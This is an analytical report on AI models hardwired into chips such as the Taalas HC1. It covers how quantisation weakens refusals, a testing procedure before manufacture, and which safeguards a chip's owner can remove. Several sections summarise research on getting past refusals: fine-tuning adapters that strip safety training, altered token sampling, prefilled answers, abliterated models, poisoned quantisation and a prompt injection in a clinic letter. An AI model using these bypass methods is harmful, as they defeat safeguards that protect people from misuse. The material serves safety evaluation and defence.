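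Loadable weights take up more space. The Exstill chip would have about two-thirds of the HC1's area and use a newer manufacturing process, but it would hold only about a fifth as many weights, though some of its space would go to storing twelve long conversations. Manohararajah and Thangarasa argue that the difference in quality is smaller than these numbers suggest. They had Taalas's public chatbot service continue the openings of various documents, then compared its word choices with those of the original Llama 3.1 8B and 35 compressed versions. From this they estimate that the HC1's compression made the model 14.6% worse at predicting text, which would put it at about the level of a good 1.7-billion-weight model. The estimate comes from a competitor and does not cover refusals.

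| Design | What is fixed | What is rewritable | What a correction requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immutable Tensor Architecture | All hardwired weights and the circuits that use them | Nothing on the chip; the host holds the conversation | A new chip | Modelled, with small FPGA tests |
| Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Unit | Almost all weights | Embedding table and stored conversation | New chips, at about $44.3 million | Simulated from a layout |
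| Taalas HC1 | Base weights | Adapters and stored conversation | An adapter if that is enough, otherwise a new chip | Built |
| ROMA, BitROM and TOM | Base weights | Adapters and stored conversation | An adapter if that is enough, otherwise a new chip | Design studies |
| CHIPSMORE | The circuits | Base weights (with limited writes), adapters and stored conversation | An adapter, or rewriting the base weights | Simulated |
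| Exstill | The model's architecture | All weights and stored conversations | Loading new weights | Simulated |

The designs in the lower rows are easier to correct, but if a chip accepts new weights from anyone, its owner can also load weights that remove the model's refusals.

### Do models change too fast for fixed chips?

The usual commercial objection to hardwiring is that the chip will be out of date before it has paid for itself. Manohararajah and Thangarasa call chips built for a single model "obsolete the moment the model changes". They are writing about small models that support a larger one. They say these small models change every few months while the jobs they do stay the same. Manohararajah and Thangarasa have a competing product to sell, but Li concedes much the same point. Li's design assumes that users update a model every one or two years, yet Meta followed Llama 3 with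 Llama 3.1 after three months.

*Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that hardware makers could keep up by releasing a new fixed chip with each major model version, about once a year. Fixed hardware used to be impractical because companies needed a different model for each task, but a single general model can now do many. Programmable hardware alongside the fixed chip would adapt the model to particular jobs. The paper also proposes going further than ROM and building models into materials such as patterned glass, where light passing through the glass performs the computation, though it offers only rough calculations for this so far.

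Supporters also argue that a new chip costs little compared with training a model. Taalas puts the ratio at about one to a hundred. The estimates from Liu and colleagues are less favourable, since their $44.3 million update would match that ratio only for a model that cost $4.4 billion to train. They estimate that the first version of a chip system would cost $38 million for an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 and $462 million for Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion weights.

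Liu and colleagues still estimate that hardwiring is cheaper. Over three years with two updates, their system would cost $274.8 million, against $530.4 million for 10,000 H100 GPUs that would produce less than a quarter as many tokens. The comparison depends on their measurement of 45 tokens per second for GPT-oss 120B on an H100, which seems far too low. The model uses only about 5 billion of its weights for each token. Even at 16 bits per weight, the H100's memory could supply them fast enough to generate about 330 tokens per second for one user, and processing several users' requests together would raise the total. If each GPU were ten times as fast as they measured, the hardwired system would cost slightly more per token than the GPUs.

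A developer that discovers a way to bypass its model's refusals can often retrain the model to fix the problem for a tiny fraction of the original training cost, so that cost is also the wrong comparison for a safety fix. Making new chips would then be most of the expense, and the owner might leave a minor fault in place until the next planned version.

Another reply is that some users want a model that doesn't change. Li suggests medical diagnosis, legal document analysis, cars and robots. A hospital that has spent months checking a model has good reason to keep using that exact model, and with a hardwired chip it knows that nobody has altered the weights since. But an uncorrected fault could do serious harm in these uses. Li compares such models to the long-term support versions of Linux, which manufacturers choose for embedded devices because they are stable. Linux developers keep releasing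 security fixes for those versions, however, while a chip with no adapters and no rewritable weights can't receive an equivalent fix to its model.

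## Testing refusal behaviour before the weights are fixed

A company that can't change a model after manufacture has to find its faults beforehand, including any loss of refusals. Hardwiring doesn't in itself remove refusal training, because the trained behaviour is part of the weights, which the factory reproduces in metal.

A hardwired model can still refuse too little, for either of two reasons. First, the maker may have started from a model without refusals. Developers often release a "base" version, trained only to predict text, alongside an "instruct" version that has also had refusal training, and other people publish copies with the refusals deliberately removed. Both heise online and Willison call the HC1's model Llama 3.1 8B without specifying the version, so a buyer should ask Taalas which one it used. Second, quantisation may have weakened the refusals, since it changes nearly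 every weight before the factory receives the design.

### Refusals at 4 bits

Most research on compression and safety concerns 4-bit weights, because people often run models in that form on laptops and phones. Early results were mixed. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Hong and colleagues in which 4-bit quantisation sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness.

The most relevant experiments for the HC1 use the same model that is hardwired into it, Llama 3.1 8B. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, put 1,067 provocative English questions to the instruct version, and another language model judged whether each answer was safe. The 16-bit original gave safe answers 93.1% of the time. Three 4-bit copies, each made with a different quantisation method, scored 93.3%, 89.5% and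 84.4%. A copy with its refusals deliberately removed scored 63.3%, so the worst quantisation method lowered the score by less than a third as much as deliberate removal did. Five linguists also rated 90.6% of the original's answers and 90.8% of the best 4-bit copy's answers as safe.

The method that worked best on Llama was the worst of the three on Mistral 7B, where it cut safe answers from 84.8% to 76.4%. A chip maker therefore can't assume that a method that worked well on one model will work on another.

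Testing only in English can also miss most of the damage. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same harmful requests in three languages, before and after compressing it to 4 bits with GPTQ, a common method that uses sample text to decide how to round the weights. Safe answers fell from 83.3% to 78.7% in English, from 31.9% to 15.3% in Arabic and from 15.2% to 6.9% in Korean. The paper counted irrelevant and nonsensical answers separately, so some of the decline may be garbled text rather than harmful help. The original model already gave few safe answers in Arabic and Korean, and hardwiring would preserve that weakness too.

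Some 4-bit copies lose far more of their refusals. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, a standard measure of writing quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest fall was in a 4-bit GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller relative of the HC1's model. Refusals held up much better in another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M. Across the six models tested in that format, a judge model found changes in refusals of no more than 2.7 points.

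Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave three small models 400 jailbreak prompts. A 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of them, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, so the lower rate did not mean it had become better at recognising harm. In a different test, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant answer for Qwen2.5 3B. Here the compressed model produced harmful content more often, in 24.2% of cases compared with 18.0% for the original.

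Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. When Kaya shuffled the rounding errors among nearby weights, or replaced them with random numbers of similar size, the average effect on refusals was close to zero. Doubling the original errors increased the effect, and reversing the sign of every error appeared to reverse it. The effect depended on the particular pattern of errors that the quantisation method had produced for that model.

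This may explain why studies disagree even about the same model. Kadadekar found that converting Llama 3.2 3B to 4 bits lowered its refusal rate by 21 points with GPTQ and 23 points with AWQ, another common method. Kaya found no such weakening in versions made with the same two methods. Kaya used different conversion software, which could produce different errors, but also used harder prompts, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the software mattered.

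### Refusals at 3 bits and below

The evidence is thinner for 3-bit weights, which the HC1 mixes with 6-bit ones. In the clearest comparison, *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compressed Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, by four methods and measured how often each version complied with harmful requests. The uncompressed model complied 0.3% of the time.

| Bits per weight | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA |
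|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.5% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 17.4% | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 29.5% | 28.6% | 25.4% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 38.6% | 40.1% | 36.9% | 82.0% |

Going from 4 bits to 3 raised the rate by 8.5 to 25 points, depending on the method. This trend is better evidence of compression's effect than the gap between the compressed models and the original, because every method except AWQ also retrains the model, which can weaken refusals on its own. Even the 8-bit copies did much worse than the original, whereas Kaya found no significant change in refusals at 8 bits after correcting for the number of tests. The rate also depends on how the software picks each token. When Chen and colleagues varied this, the 4-bit AWQ model's rate reached 42.4%.

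Compressing a model to fewer bits doesn't always lower its refusal rate further. In Kadadekar's tests, a 3-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B had a refusal rate 14 percentage points below the original's, a much smaller drop than in the two worst 4-bit versions. Kharinaev and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B at 2 bits. The better of their two methods gave 89.0% safe answers, about as many as one of the 4-bit copies. With the other method, human raters found 13.5% of answers unsafe, up from 7.4% for the original, and another 6.3% were gibberish or repetition.

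None of these studies tested Llama 3.1 8B with 3-bit weights or with Taalas's mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights. The 6-bit weights might protect the model's refusals, but a mixture doesn't guarantee this. In Kaya's test of Qwen2.5 3B, a mixture of 4-bit and 6-bit weights raised the rate of harmful continuations by 8.0 points, slightly more than 4-bit weights alone did.

Nobody appears to have published a safety test of the HC1 or its public chatbot. Exstill estimated how much compression harmed the HC1's text prediction, but that doesn't show whether it changed the model's refusals. In one of Kaya's experiments, a Llama model's rate of complying with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 percentage points even though its predictions barely changed. Anyone could send harmful requests to the chatbot and count the refusals, but some refusals might come from a filter or a system prompt on the host.

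### Repairing refusals before manufacture

If compression has weakened a model's refusals, the maker can still repair them while the weights are in a file. Chen and colleagues developed a way to do this by giving the same prompts to the original and compressed models, then training the compressed model to prefer the original's answers. They change only the weights that matter most for safety and keep the repaired weights in the same low-precision format, which a chip with a fixed number of bits per weight requires.

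The repaired Llama 2 complied with 1.8% of harmful requests at 4 bits and 5.9% at 3 bits. The 3-bit rate is much lower than the figures in the table but still about twenty times the original model's rate. Repairing the 4-bit model took just over an hour of GPU time, which costs very little compared with a set of masks.

Al Hakim and colleagues instead keep the most safety-critical weights at 16 bits and compress the rest. Their main experiment protected 60% of the weights, for an average of 11.2 bits per weight, which would defeat the purpose of compressing a model for a chip like the HC1. A milder version might work on hardware that already stores weights at both 3 and 6 bits, with the 6-bit positions going to the weights that refusals depend on most. Nobody has reported testing this.

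Retraining can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. The LLM-QAT method in the table retrains a model to compensate for rounding. When Chen and colleagues used training text that included a few examples meant to make the model obedient, the 4-bit Llama 2 complied with 82.9% of harmful requests, compared with 16.9% after training on ordinary conversations. A maker that retrains a model for its chip should therefore check the training text as carefully as the result.

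### A test procedure

After making any repairs, the maker should begin by freezing the exact compressed weights that the factory will use. It can calculate a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and later check that the mask pattern came from the same file. Testing only the original model is not enough, because Kaya cites work showing that an attacker can design a model to behave well at full precision and badly once someone quantises it. This is a particular concern for a chip maker that downloads its models. A maker can also test the wrong version by accident, which would have happened to anyone who relied on the official release of the three-valued model that Pai converted.

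Engineers can then run the frozen weights on GPUs with software that imitates the chip. The software has to copy the chip's arithmetic too, including the precision of the key-value cache. Designers have a reason to compress this cache if the chip has little SRAM. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused 65.3% of 320 harmful requests with a 16-bit cache, almost as many at 4 bits, and only 34.7% at 2 bits. At 3 bits, refusals rose to 76.6%, so a tester who looked only at the total would have thought the model safer, even though it complied with 12% of the requests it had refused at 16 bits.

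The next step is to give the original and emulated models the same prompts and compare their answers. The prompts should include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and the kinds of misuse most likely in the product. A few changed answers don't show that compression weakened the model. In Kaya's tests, the judge's verdict changed on 3 to 10% of prompts even for 8-bit copies, although their overall rates hardly moved. If compression has no overall effect, about as many prompts should change from refusal to compliance as the other way. With the 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B, 54 prompts changed to refusal and 13 to compliance, a split that chance would produce less than once in a million tests. An 8-bit copy is a useful control because it shows how much variation to expect from a nearly harmless change.

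Counting refusals also takes care. Searching for phrases such as "I can't help" is easy but unreliable, and Kadadekar found that this method and a judge model differed by as much as 65 points on the same answers. Judge models make mistakes too. In one of Kaya's tests, the judge flagged harmful content in 21.1% of answers, whereas Kaya's own reading gave an estimate of 38.3%. Much of the disagreement was over answers that the test cut off after 128 tokens, just as the model was beginning to comply. Testers should allow full-length answers and have people read a sample, including some that the judge passed.

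Over-refusal needs its own test, because a chip that refuses too much is also hard to correct. An operator whose model won't answer ordinary medical questions might load an adapter that weakens its useful refusals as well. XSTest, a common test for this problem, mixes harmless questions that sound dangerous with unsafe ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page marks it as saturated, which usually means models score too high for the test to distinguish them. XSTest also didn't detect the change in Kaya's 4-bit Llama, which refused about as many of the safe XSTest questions as before, although its refusal rate on harmless requests written like jailbreaks rose by 5.7 percentage points.

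The maker should repeat the main tests in every language the product will support, and in some that it won't, because users can type in any language. Kharinaev and colleagues describe a test set, XSafety, with 2,800 questions in each of ten languages. Native speakers should check some of the answers, because a low number of safe answers may mean either that the model is helping with harmful requests or that it can't write the language properly. These two problems need different remedies.

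The maker must run another round of testing for every adapter it intends to permit, including those for harmless purposes. The QLoRA method in the table trains an adapter on top of a quantised model, much as a developer might for the HC1. Even when Chen and colleagues trained only on harmless conversations, the resulting 4-bit Llama 2 complied with 42.3% of harmful requests. Testing each adapter separately is enough only if the chip can't combine them.

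The maker should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose one that the model has already met. For most requests, it could require that the chip's model comply at most, say, two percentage points more often than the original in any language. The test would need enough prompts to rule out a larger increase, probably more than several hundred. The original must also be acceptable in its own right, because a chip that matches it will share its weaknesses. For the most dangerous requests, such as help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people, the maker could require no failures.

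Looking inside the model can't replace these tests. Researchers have linked refusal to a particular direction in the numbers that pass between a model's layers. Kadadekar found that this direction was nearly unchanged in every compressed model examined, including those that had stopped refusing many requests.

Finally, the maker should repeat the tests on the first chips before ordering the rest. If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, a digital chip and an accurate emulator should produce identical text. Comparing their outputs can reveal even small changes to the weights. In Kaya's experiment, running the same weights twice gave identical answers every time, whereas 8-bit copies matched the original's full answer in only 7 to 35% of cases. Any mismatch could mean a manufacturing defect, a wrong mask or a mistake in the emulator, and engineers should find the cause even if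 the chip passes the tests. They need to test several chips, since a defect may affect only one.

### What a clean result can prove

Suppose a model answers n harmful requests without a single failure. Its true failure rate might still be above zero. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible at the 95% confidence level:

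upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 clean answers, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. To lower that bound to 1 in 100,000, the tester needs 300,000 clean answers.

Even that rate would allow many failures on a chip as fast as the HC1. At 17,000 tokens per second and 300 tokens per answer, one chip can produce about 57 answers a second, or 4.9 million a day. If every request were a harmful one of the kind tested, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean about 49 failures a day from each chip. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, each chip would average about one failure every 20 days, but 10,000 chips would produce about 490 failures a day.

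The test answers are harder to check than to generate. An HC1 could generate all 300,000 in about an hour and a half, and GPUs imitating it might take a few hours or days. A person reading one answer a minute for eight hours a day would need 625 working days, so a judge model would have to do most of the checking. If the judge missed half of the failures, the tester would need 600,000 answers with no detected failures to reach the same bound. The trials must also be independent, so 300 answers to each of 1,000 prompts are much weaker evidence than one answer to each of 300,000 prompts.

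A model like the one on the HC1 would fall far short of this standard on ordinary safety tests. In the study by Kharinaev and colleagues, human raters judged 7.4% of the uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B's answers unsafe. At that rate, the first failure would typically come within the first 14 questions. A zero-failure requirement is therefore realistic only for a narrow group of requests, or for the model and its filters together. A result for the model with its filters applies only while the filters are running.

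### Why attackers do better than test prompts

The bound of 3/n holds only if future requests resemble the test prompts. This may be roughly true of ordinary users, but an attacker looks for requests that the model fails to refuse. Suppose one in 100,000 variations of a harmful prompt gets past the model's refusals. Someone with an HC1 could try that many in about half an hour, provided they had software to write the variations and check the answers. They could then post the successful prompt online. Every chip with the same weights and settings would be vulnerable to it, and the developer could not retrain those weights to block it.

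An attacker who controls the host can change more than the prompt. When Chen and colleagues varied the rules for picking each token, the uncompressed Llama 2 complied with 18 to 30% of harmful requests, compared with 0.3% in their standard test. The owner can also write the start of the answer, as Kaya did, if the host software allows it. Kaya does not consider this a realistic attack on a model running on someone's own computer, because the owner could alter the weights to remove the refusals instead. The owner of a hardwired chip can't alter the weights, so this attack is more important to test on a model that will be hardwired.

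The maker therefore needs people and automated search tools to attack the emulated model, with the same control over the host that a buyer would have. The maker should report how much time, skill and computing power the attackers needed to get harmful help, and what kind of help they got. A failure rate is less useful because it depends on how the attackers chose their attempts. If a skilled tester can reliably bypass the model's safeguards in an afternoon, the maker should assume that buyers will too, however many standard prompts the model answered safely.

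## What the chip's owner can change and what the developer can no longer see or stop

Refusal training is part of the weights, so it goes wherever the chip goes. Filters, monitoring and the other external safeguards work only while someone who wants them controls the host. This section compares what happens to each safeguard on an HC1 card in a provider's data centre and on an identical card in a customer's own computer.

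### The external safeguards, one at a time

In the data centre, the provider can put a system prompt before every request, as it would with a GPU. On the HC1, though, a 1,000-token system prompt takes up about 131 megabytes of the chip's limited SRAM at 16 bits. The customer can write a different system prompt or use none. Bajic says the HC1's context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, is configurable. If the window is small and the host software drops the oldest text to make room, the safety instructions in the system prompt may be dropped first.

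Filters also work in the data centre, but the chip's speed gives the provider a reason to cut them back. The HC1 takes about 18 milliseconds to produce a 300-token answer. If a filter needed 100 milliseconds to check it, the user would wait more than six times as long. A provider that advertises instant answers might choose a cruder filter, or check the text after the user has seen it. The customer doesn't have to run a filter.

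A provider can log what its users ask. One HC1 running constantly would generate about 1.5 billion tokens a day, or roughly 6 gigabytes of English text. That is easy to store but far too much for people to read, so software would have to pick out the suspicious accounts. When the customer runs the card offline, nobody else has any logs. If the model's developer and the provider are different companies, as with the HC1, the developer may see nothing in either case.

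The provider can also limit how many requests each user makes and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. A customer who owns the card has no account to close, and only the chip's speed limits how much text the model can write. The seller can still refuse to supply more chips. *AI baked into silicon* points out that people can't copy chips as they copy files, so anyone who wants more capacity has to get another chip from someone who has one.

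A provider can install a new filter or adapter in minutes, but a software update can't replace the built-in model, as *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* confirms. While it waits for new chips, a provider whose system combines hardwired chips with GPUs, as AMD plans, could load a corrected model on the GPUs and send the riskiest requests there. A customer with a single card may have nowhere else to send risky requests, and can ignore any new filter or adapter the seller offers.

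Finally, a provider can withdraw a dangerous model by switching off the chips that run it. This costs more than withdrawing a model from GPUs, which can run a different model the next day. An HC1 can't run another model and becomes scrap, so a provider with thousands of them has a financial reason to tolerate a flaw. If customers own the chips, the seller can stop making more and ask for the existing ones back, but it can't switch them off unless someone built in a way to do that.

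| Safeguard | Hardwired chip, hosted by a provider | Hardwired chip, owned by the user | Same model on the user's own GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Works, but uses scarce SRAM | User can change or delete it | User can change or delete it |
| Filters | Work, but may slow answers noticeably | User can delete them | User can delete them |
| Monitoring | Provider can log every request | None if offline | None if offline |
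| Rate limits | Provider sets them | Only the chip's speed | Only the GPU's speed |
| Account bans | Provider can close an account | No account to close | No account to close |
| New filters or adapters | Provider can install them | Only if the user installs them | Only if the user installs them |
| Corrected base weights | Need new chips | Need a new chip | User can download them |
| Withdrawal | Provider can switch the service off | Seller can stop production | Existing copies keep working |

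### What hardwiring adds to the loss

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own GPU already does so without most of these safeguards. The safeguards are lost because the user owns the hardware and runs it offline, whether the weights are stored in a file or wired into the chip. The governance claim is therefore largely right about chips that people own and run offline, but largely wrong about chips in a data centre.

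Hardwiring takes away the chance to correct the base weights in both places. This mainly hurts careful owners, because people who want to misuse a model would keep the old version anyway. Suppose a clinic uses a model to summarise letters, and researchers discover that an instruction hidden in a letter can make the model leave out a patient's allergies. If the clinic ran the model on a GPU, it could install a retrained version as soon as the developer released one. With an HC1, it could filter incoming letters or try an adapter. With a chip that has no adapters, it could only filter the letters or stop using the model.

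A chip's owner doesn't always control the device it sits in. Someone who buys a hearing aid with a built-in language model would probably have no easy way to edit the software around the chip, so the manufacturer's filter would stay in place for most users. If the chip is on a card in an ordinary computer, the buyer installs the software and can easily change it.

### What the owner controls on the host

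The owner of a card decides what text reaches the chip and what happens to the output. The owner would control much more in Li's Immutable Tensor Architecture, where the chip has no memory and leaves much of the work to the host. The chip sends back a score for each of the 32,000 tokens that Llama 2 can write, and the host picks one. The owner can therefore have the host pick a token other than the highest-scoring one at every step. Tests by Chen and colleagues showed that changing only the rules for picking tokens can get past many refusals.

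Taalas has not disclosed whether the HC1 or the host computer picks the next token. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 possible tokens, so sending the host a 16-bit score for each one would take about 4.4 gigabytes per second at the chip's claimed speed. A fast PCI-Express slot can carry that much, but picking the token on the chip would avoid the traffic and let Taalas restrict which selection rules the owner can use. A buyer concerned about misuse should ask Taalas which approach it took.

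### Adapters and who may load them

The owner's most powerful option on a chip like the HC1 is an adapter, because it affects every answer. Taalas advertises fine-tuning as a feature of its hardwired models, and its executives mentioned adapters in the launch post and to The Next Platform.

None of these statements specifies who may load an adapter. It could be Taalas alone, a business that buys the cards, or anyone who controls a host. AMD did not mention adapters when it announced the purchase. If only Taalas can load them, it can test each one before use, but if any owner can, an owner can use one to undo the model's refusal training at any time.

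Hosting the chip doesn't remove this risk if the provider lets customers supply their own adapters or training data. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues spent a few dollars on a developer's fine-tuning service to remove the safety behaviour of a commercial model whose weights they never had.

SRAM loses its contents when the power goes off, so the adapter has to be stored elsewhere and reloaded at each start. If it is stored on the host's disk, whoever controls the host can replace the file, unless the chip accepts only adapters with a valid digital signature. Replacing the file doesn't change the ROM, so someone who moves the card to a clean computer gets the original model back.

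A small adapter can have a large effect. A rank-16 adapter that covers every weight grid in the layers of Llama 3.1 8B contains about 42 million weights, roughly 0.5% of the model. At 16 bits it takes up 84 megabytes, the same space as about 640 tokens of conversation. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish used low-rank adaptation to cut the refusal rate of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, which is almost nine times the size of the model on the HC1, to about 1%. They used a single graphics card and spent less than $200.

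Nobody appears to have reported trying this on an HC1. Taalas may limit the size of adapters or the layers they can affect, and an adapter made for the original Llama might work less well with the chip's compressed weights. Either could make the refusals harder to remove, but a buyer has no evidence that they would prevent it.

According to *AI baked into silicon*, removing guardrails through the HC1's memory would be harder than fine-tuning an open-weight model, but possible for someone with resources, and a successful method would spread. The essay treats this as hacking, but owners won't need to hack anything if Taalas lets them load adapters as a normal feature. Either way, the essay is right that a method would spread, because an adapter is a file that one person could make and every owner of the same chip could download, even though nobody can copy the chip.

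Manufacturers may also use adapters. A participant in *chat jimmy a nearly instantaneous ai chatbot* attributes to Taalas a patent on memory errors, which describes refining the model separately for each chip, possibly during final testing and assembly. If the HC1 worked this way, two chips with the same ROM could behave slightly differently, and an owner who removed the factory's adapter would get a worse model. The HC1 seems unlikely to work this way if it is fully digital, because digital memory should return the same weights on every working chip.

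### How reliably people remove refusals from open-weight models

Most experience with removing refusals comes from downloadable models. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. Their makers had edited the weights to stop the models refusing. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop can now do it.

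Schwartz has a commercial interest in the problem because his company sells safety testing, but the number of listed models supports his account. That number doesn't show how many people use the models or for what, and many may be variants of the same few originals. NPR found only anecdotal evidence of harmful use, including a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used an "uncensored" model to research explosives. Schwartz and a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre also described legitimate uses, such as security research and simulating attacks for the police.

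Models with their refusals removed comply with almost every request. In a pilot test published in July 2026, counterterrorism specialists put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, without using jailbreaks, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Across all the models, 57% of answers were full refusals and about a third gave meaningful help. Two models that third parties had stripped of their safety training complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Two models are a small sample, but the specialists asked each question only once, and a user who persisted after a refusal would probably get more help.

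The figures look inconsistent with the study by Kharinaev and colleagues, in which a copy of Llama 3.1 8B without its refusals still gave mostly safe answers. Differences in the kinds of questions asked may explain much of this. A model can often answer a provocative question safely without refusing, but any useful answer to a request for help with an attack is harmful.

Removing refusals can also damage the rest of the model. Researchers have found that the altered models can perform worse and make decisions differently in unintended ways, and the effects become less predictable as models get larger. This does little to deter someone who mainly wants a model that complies. The damage could matter more on the HC1, where compression has already reduced the model's quality.

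The editing behind those 6,000 models changes the base weights, so nobody can apply it to a finished hardwired chip. An owner who wants the same result has to get it through an adapter or the host.

### Whether a chip without adapters is safer than a download

A chip that accepts no adapters therefore has an advantage over a downloadable model. Someone can edit a downloaded model so that it permanently stops refusing, and every copy of the edited model will behave the same way. The model on a fixed chip keeps its refusals, so the user has to get past them with each new request. Fixed weights also protect owners who don't want to misuse the model, because malicious software on the host can't secretly replace the base model with an altered one, though it can still interfere with the text going in and out.

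This advantage shrinks if a user finds a jailbreak that works for many requests, because software on the host can then apply it automatically. To the user, the effect is much the same as removing the refusals permanently. Refusals can also be weak to begin with. In the counterterrorism test, unmodified models complied with 17 to 42% of requests, depending on how the testers phrased the purpose.

What the owner can change also depends on how work is divided between the chip and the host. With Li's chip, a skilled owner could interfere with the intermediate results that pass through the host, about 832 kilobytes per token for Llama 2 7B. A chip that did all its calculations internally and exchanged only text with the host would give the owner much less to interfere with.

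Designers also have good reasons to make some weights rewritable. Li suggests a hybrid chip that hardwires 60 to 70% of the weights and keeps the rest in SRAM, so a developer could partly update or fine-tune the model. Li expects the chip to keep 70 to 80% of the energy advantage. The rewritable part would make refusals easier to repair but also easier to remove, so the designer would have to decide who could write to it.

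A fixed chip can prevent misuse only if the user has no better option. Someone who wants Llama 3.1 8B without refusals can download the original and have it edited, or look for an edited copy. They would need to attack an HC1 only if they wanted its speed. A fixed chip offers the most protection when it takes no adapters and holds a capable model whose weights are not available anywhere else. That protection then depends on whether anyone can copy the weights off the chip.

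### Copying the weights out of the chip

The weights of a hardwired model are visible in principle, because they are part of the chip's structure. A laboratory can remove the chip's layers one at a time, photograph them with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit. Li estimates this would cost more than $50,000, compared with $2,000 to copy the weights from a system that stores them as software. These estimates are the basis for the claim that hardwiring makes a model 25 times as expensive to steal.

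The ratio depends heavily on the estimated cost of copying from software. Elsewhere in the same paper, Li puts that cost at $1,000, which would double the ratio, and at zero, which would make the ratio undefined. All of these figures are for a thief who can already run programs on the machine that holds the weights. Stealing the weights from a well-guarded data centre could cost far more.

The $50,000 figure may also be too low. Li estimates that the equipment costs $500,000 to $2 million, that renting a laboratory instead costs $5,000 to $10,000 a day, and that the work takes three to six months. At those rates, $50,000 pays for five to ten days in the laboratory. Renting it for the whole period would cost about $450,000 to $1.8 million, before paying the specialists. The $50,000 figure makes sense only if nearly all of the work happens outside the laboratory.

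Li bases the estimate on published work about cryptographic chips, and assumes a 28-nanometre process and a separate circuit for every weight. The HC1's weights are harder to recover in one respect, because its 6-nanometre process produces smaller features that are harder to photograph. But they are easier to recover in others, because only two metal layers change from model to model and the memory cells form a regular pattern. Someone who had worked out how the first HC1 stores its weights could reuse that knowledge on every later model built on the same base design.

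An attacker might be able to extract the weights without opening the chip. The chip's power consumption varies slightly with the numbers it processes, and the weights never change, so measurements over millions of cycles could gradually reveal them. Li lists a $50,000 oscilloscope and $20,000 of probes for this, and acknowledges that such an attack might cost less than taking the chip apart. But researchers usually use the technique to recover secret keys of 128 to 256 bits, and eight billion weights at 3 bits each come to 24 billion bits. Designers can also disguise the power signal, which Li estimates would add 10 to 20% to the chip's area and power consumption.

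Li considers the $50,000 barrier a practical deterrent for models that cost $500,000 to $5 million to train. It would discourage a casual pirate, but a competitor could get such a model for 1 to 10% of its training cost. For models costing over $50 million to train, Li recommends extra protection, such as secure boot, which checks a device's software when it starts, and physical unclonable functions, which give each chip a unique identity. Neither would hide the weights from someone photographing the metal, because that person doesn't need to run the chip and the pattern is the same on every copy.

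The thief also has to succeed only once. After that, other people can copy the model as a file, run it on GPUs and remove its refusals, as they can with any open-weight model. Owners of the original chips would still be unable to correct the model in their chips.

The difficulty of extracting the weights from the chip doesn't protect an open-weight model like the one on the HC1, since anyone can download Meta's original. An attacker can also look for weaknesses by running the original on a GPU, and some of the prompts that get past its safeguards will probably work on the compressed copy in the chip.

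## How much a hardwired chip adds to the risk of misuse

Anyone who wants to misuse Llama 3.1 8B can already download it, remove its refusals and run it on an ordinary GPU. A hardwired chip adds risk only to the extent that it would help them more than that GPU. It might give them a more capable model, more speed, lower costs or a better chance of going unnoticed.

### Capability, speed and concealment

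Hardwiring doesn't make a model more capable. The HC1's version of Llama is probably weaker than the downloadable version because Taalas compressed it heavily. CNX Software found that the public demonstration sometimes gave wrong answers, and Bajic describes the model as "clearly not on the leading edge".

The HC1's main advantage is speed, though how much faster it is depends on the figure used for Nvidia's B200. Notebookcheck reports 353 tokens per second for the B200, while ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200* reports 594. Both attribute their figures to Taalas. The HC1 would be 48 times as fast by the first figure and nearly 29 times by the second.

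These ratios are for a single user. Someone sending out a million messages doesn't need each one quickly, and can have a GPU write many at once. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) measured Llama 3.1 8B on an Nvidia H100. With 64 requests at a time, the GPU drew 288 watts and used 0.091 joules per token, which works out to about 3,200 tokens per second. The 17,000 tokens per second claimed for the HC1 is only about five times that.

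Running a model offline hides its use from any provider, whether the model is on a hardwired chip or a GPU. Hardwired chips could make a very large operation easier to hide, because they need less power for the same output. A server with ten HC1 cards uses 2.5 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle, and should produce 170,000 tokens per second. Matching that at Verma's rate would take 54 H100s, and the GPUs alone would draw more than 15 kilowatts. But few people would need that much text, which comes to 49 million messages a day at 300 tokens each.

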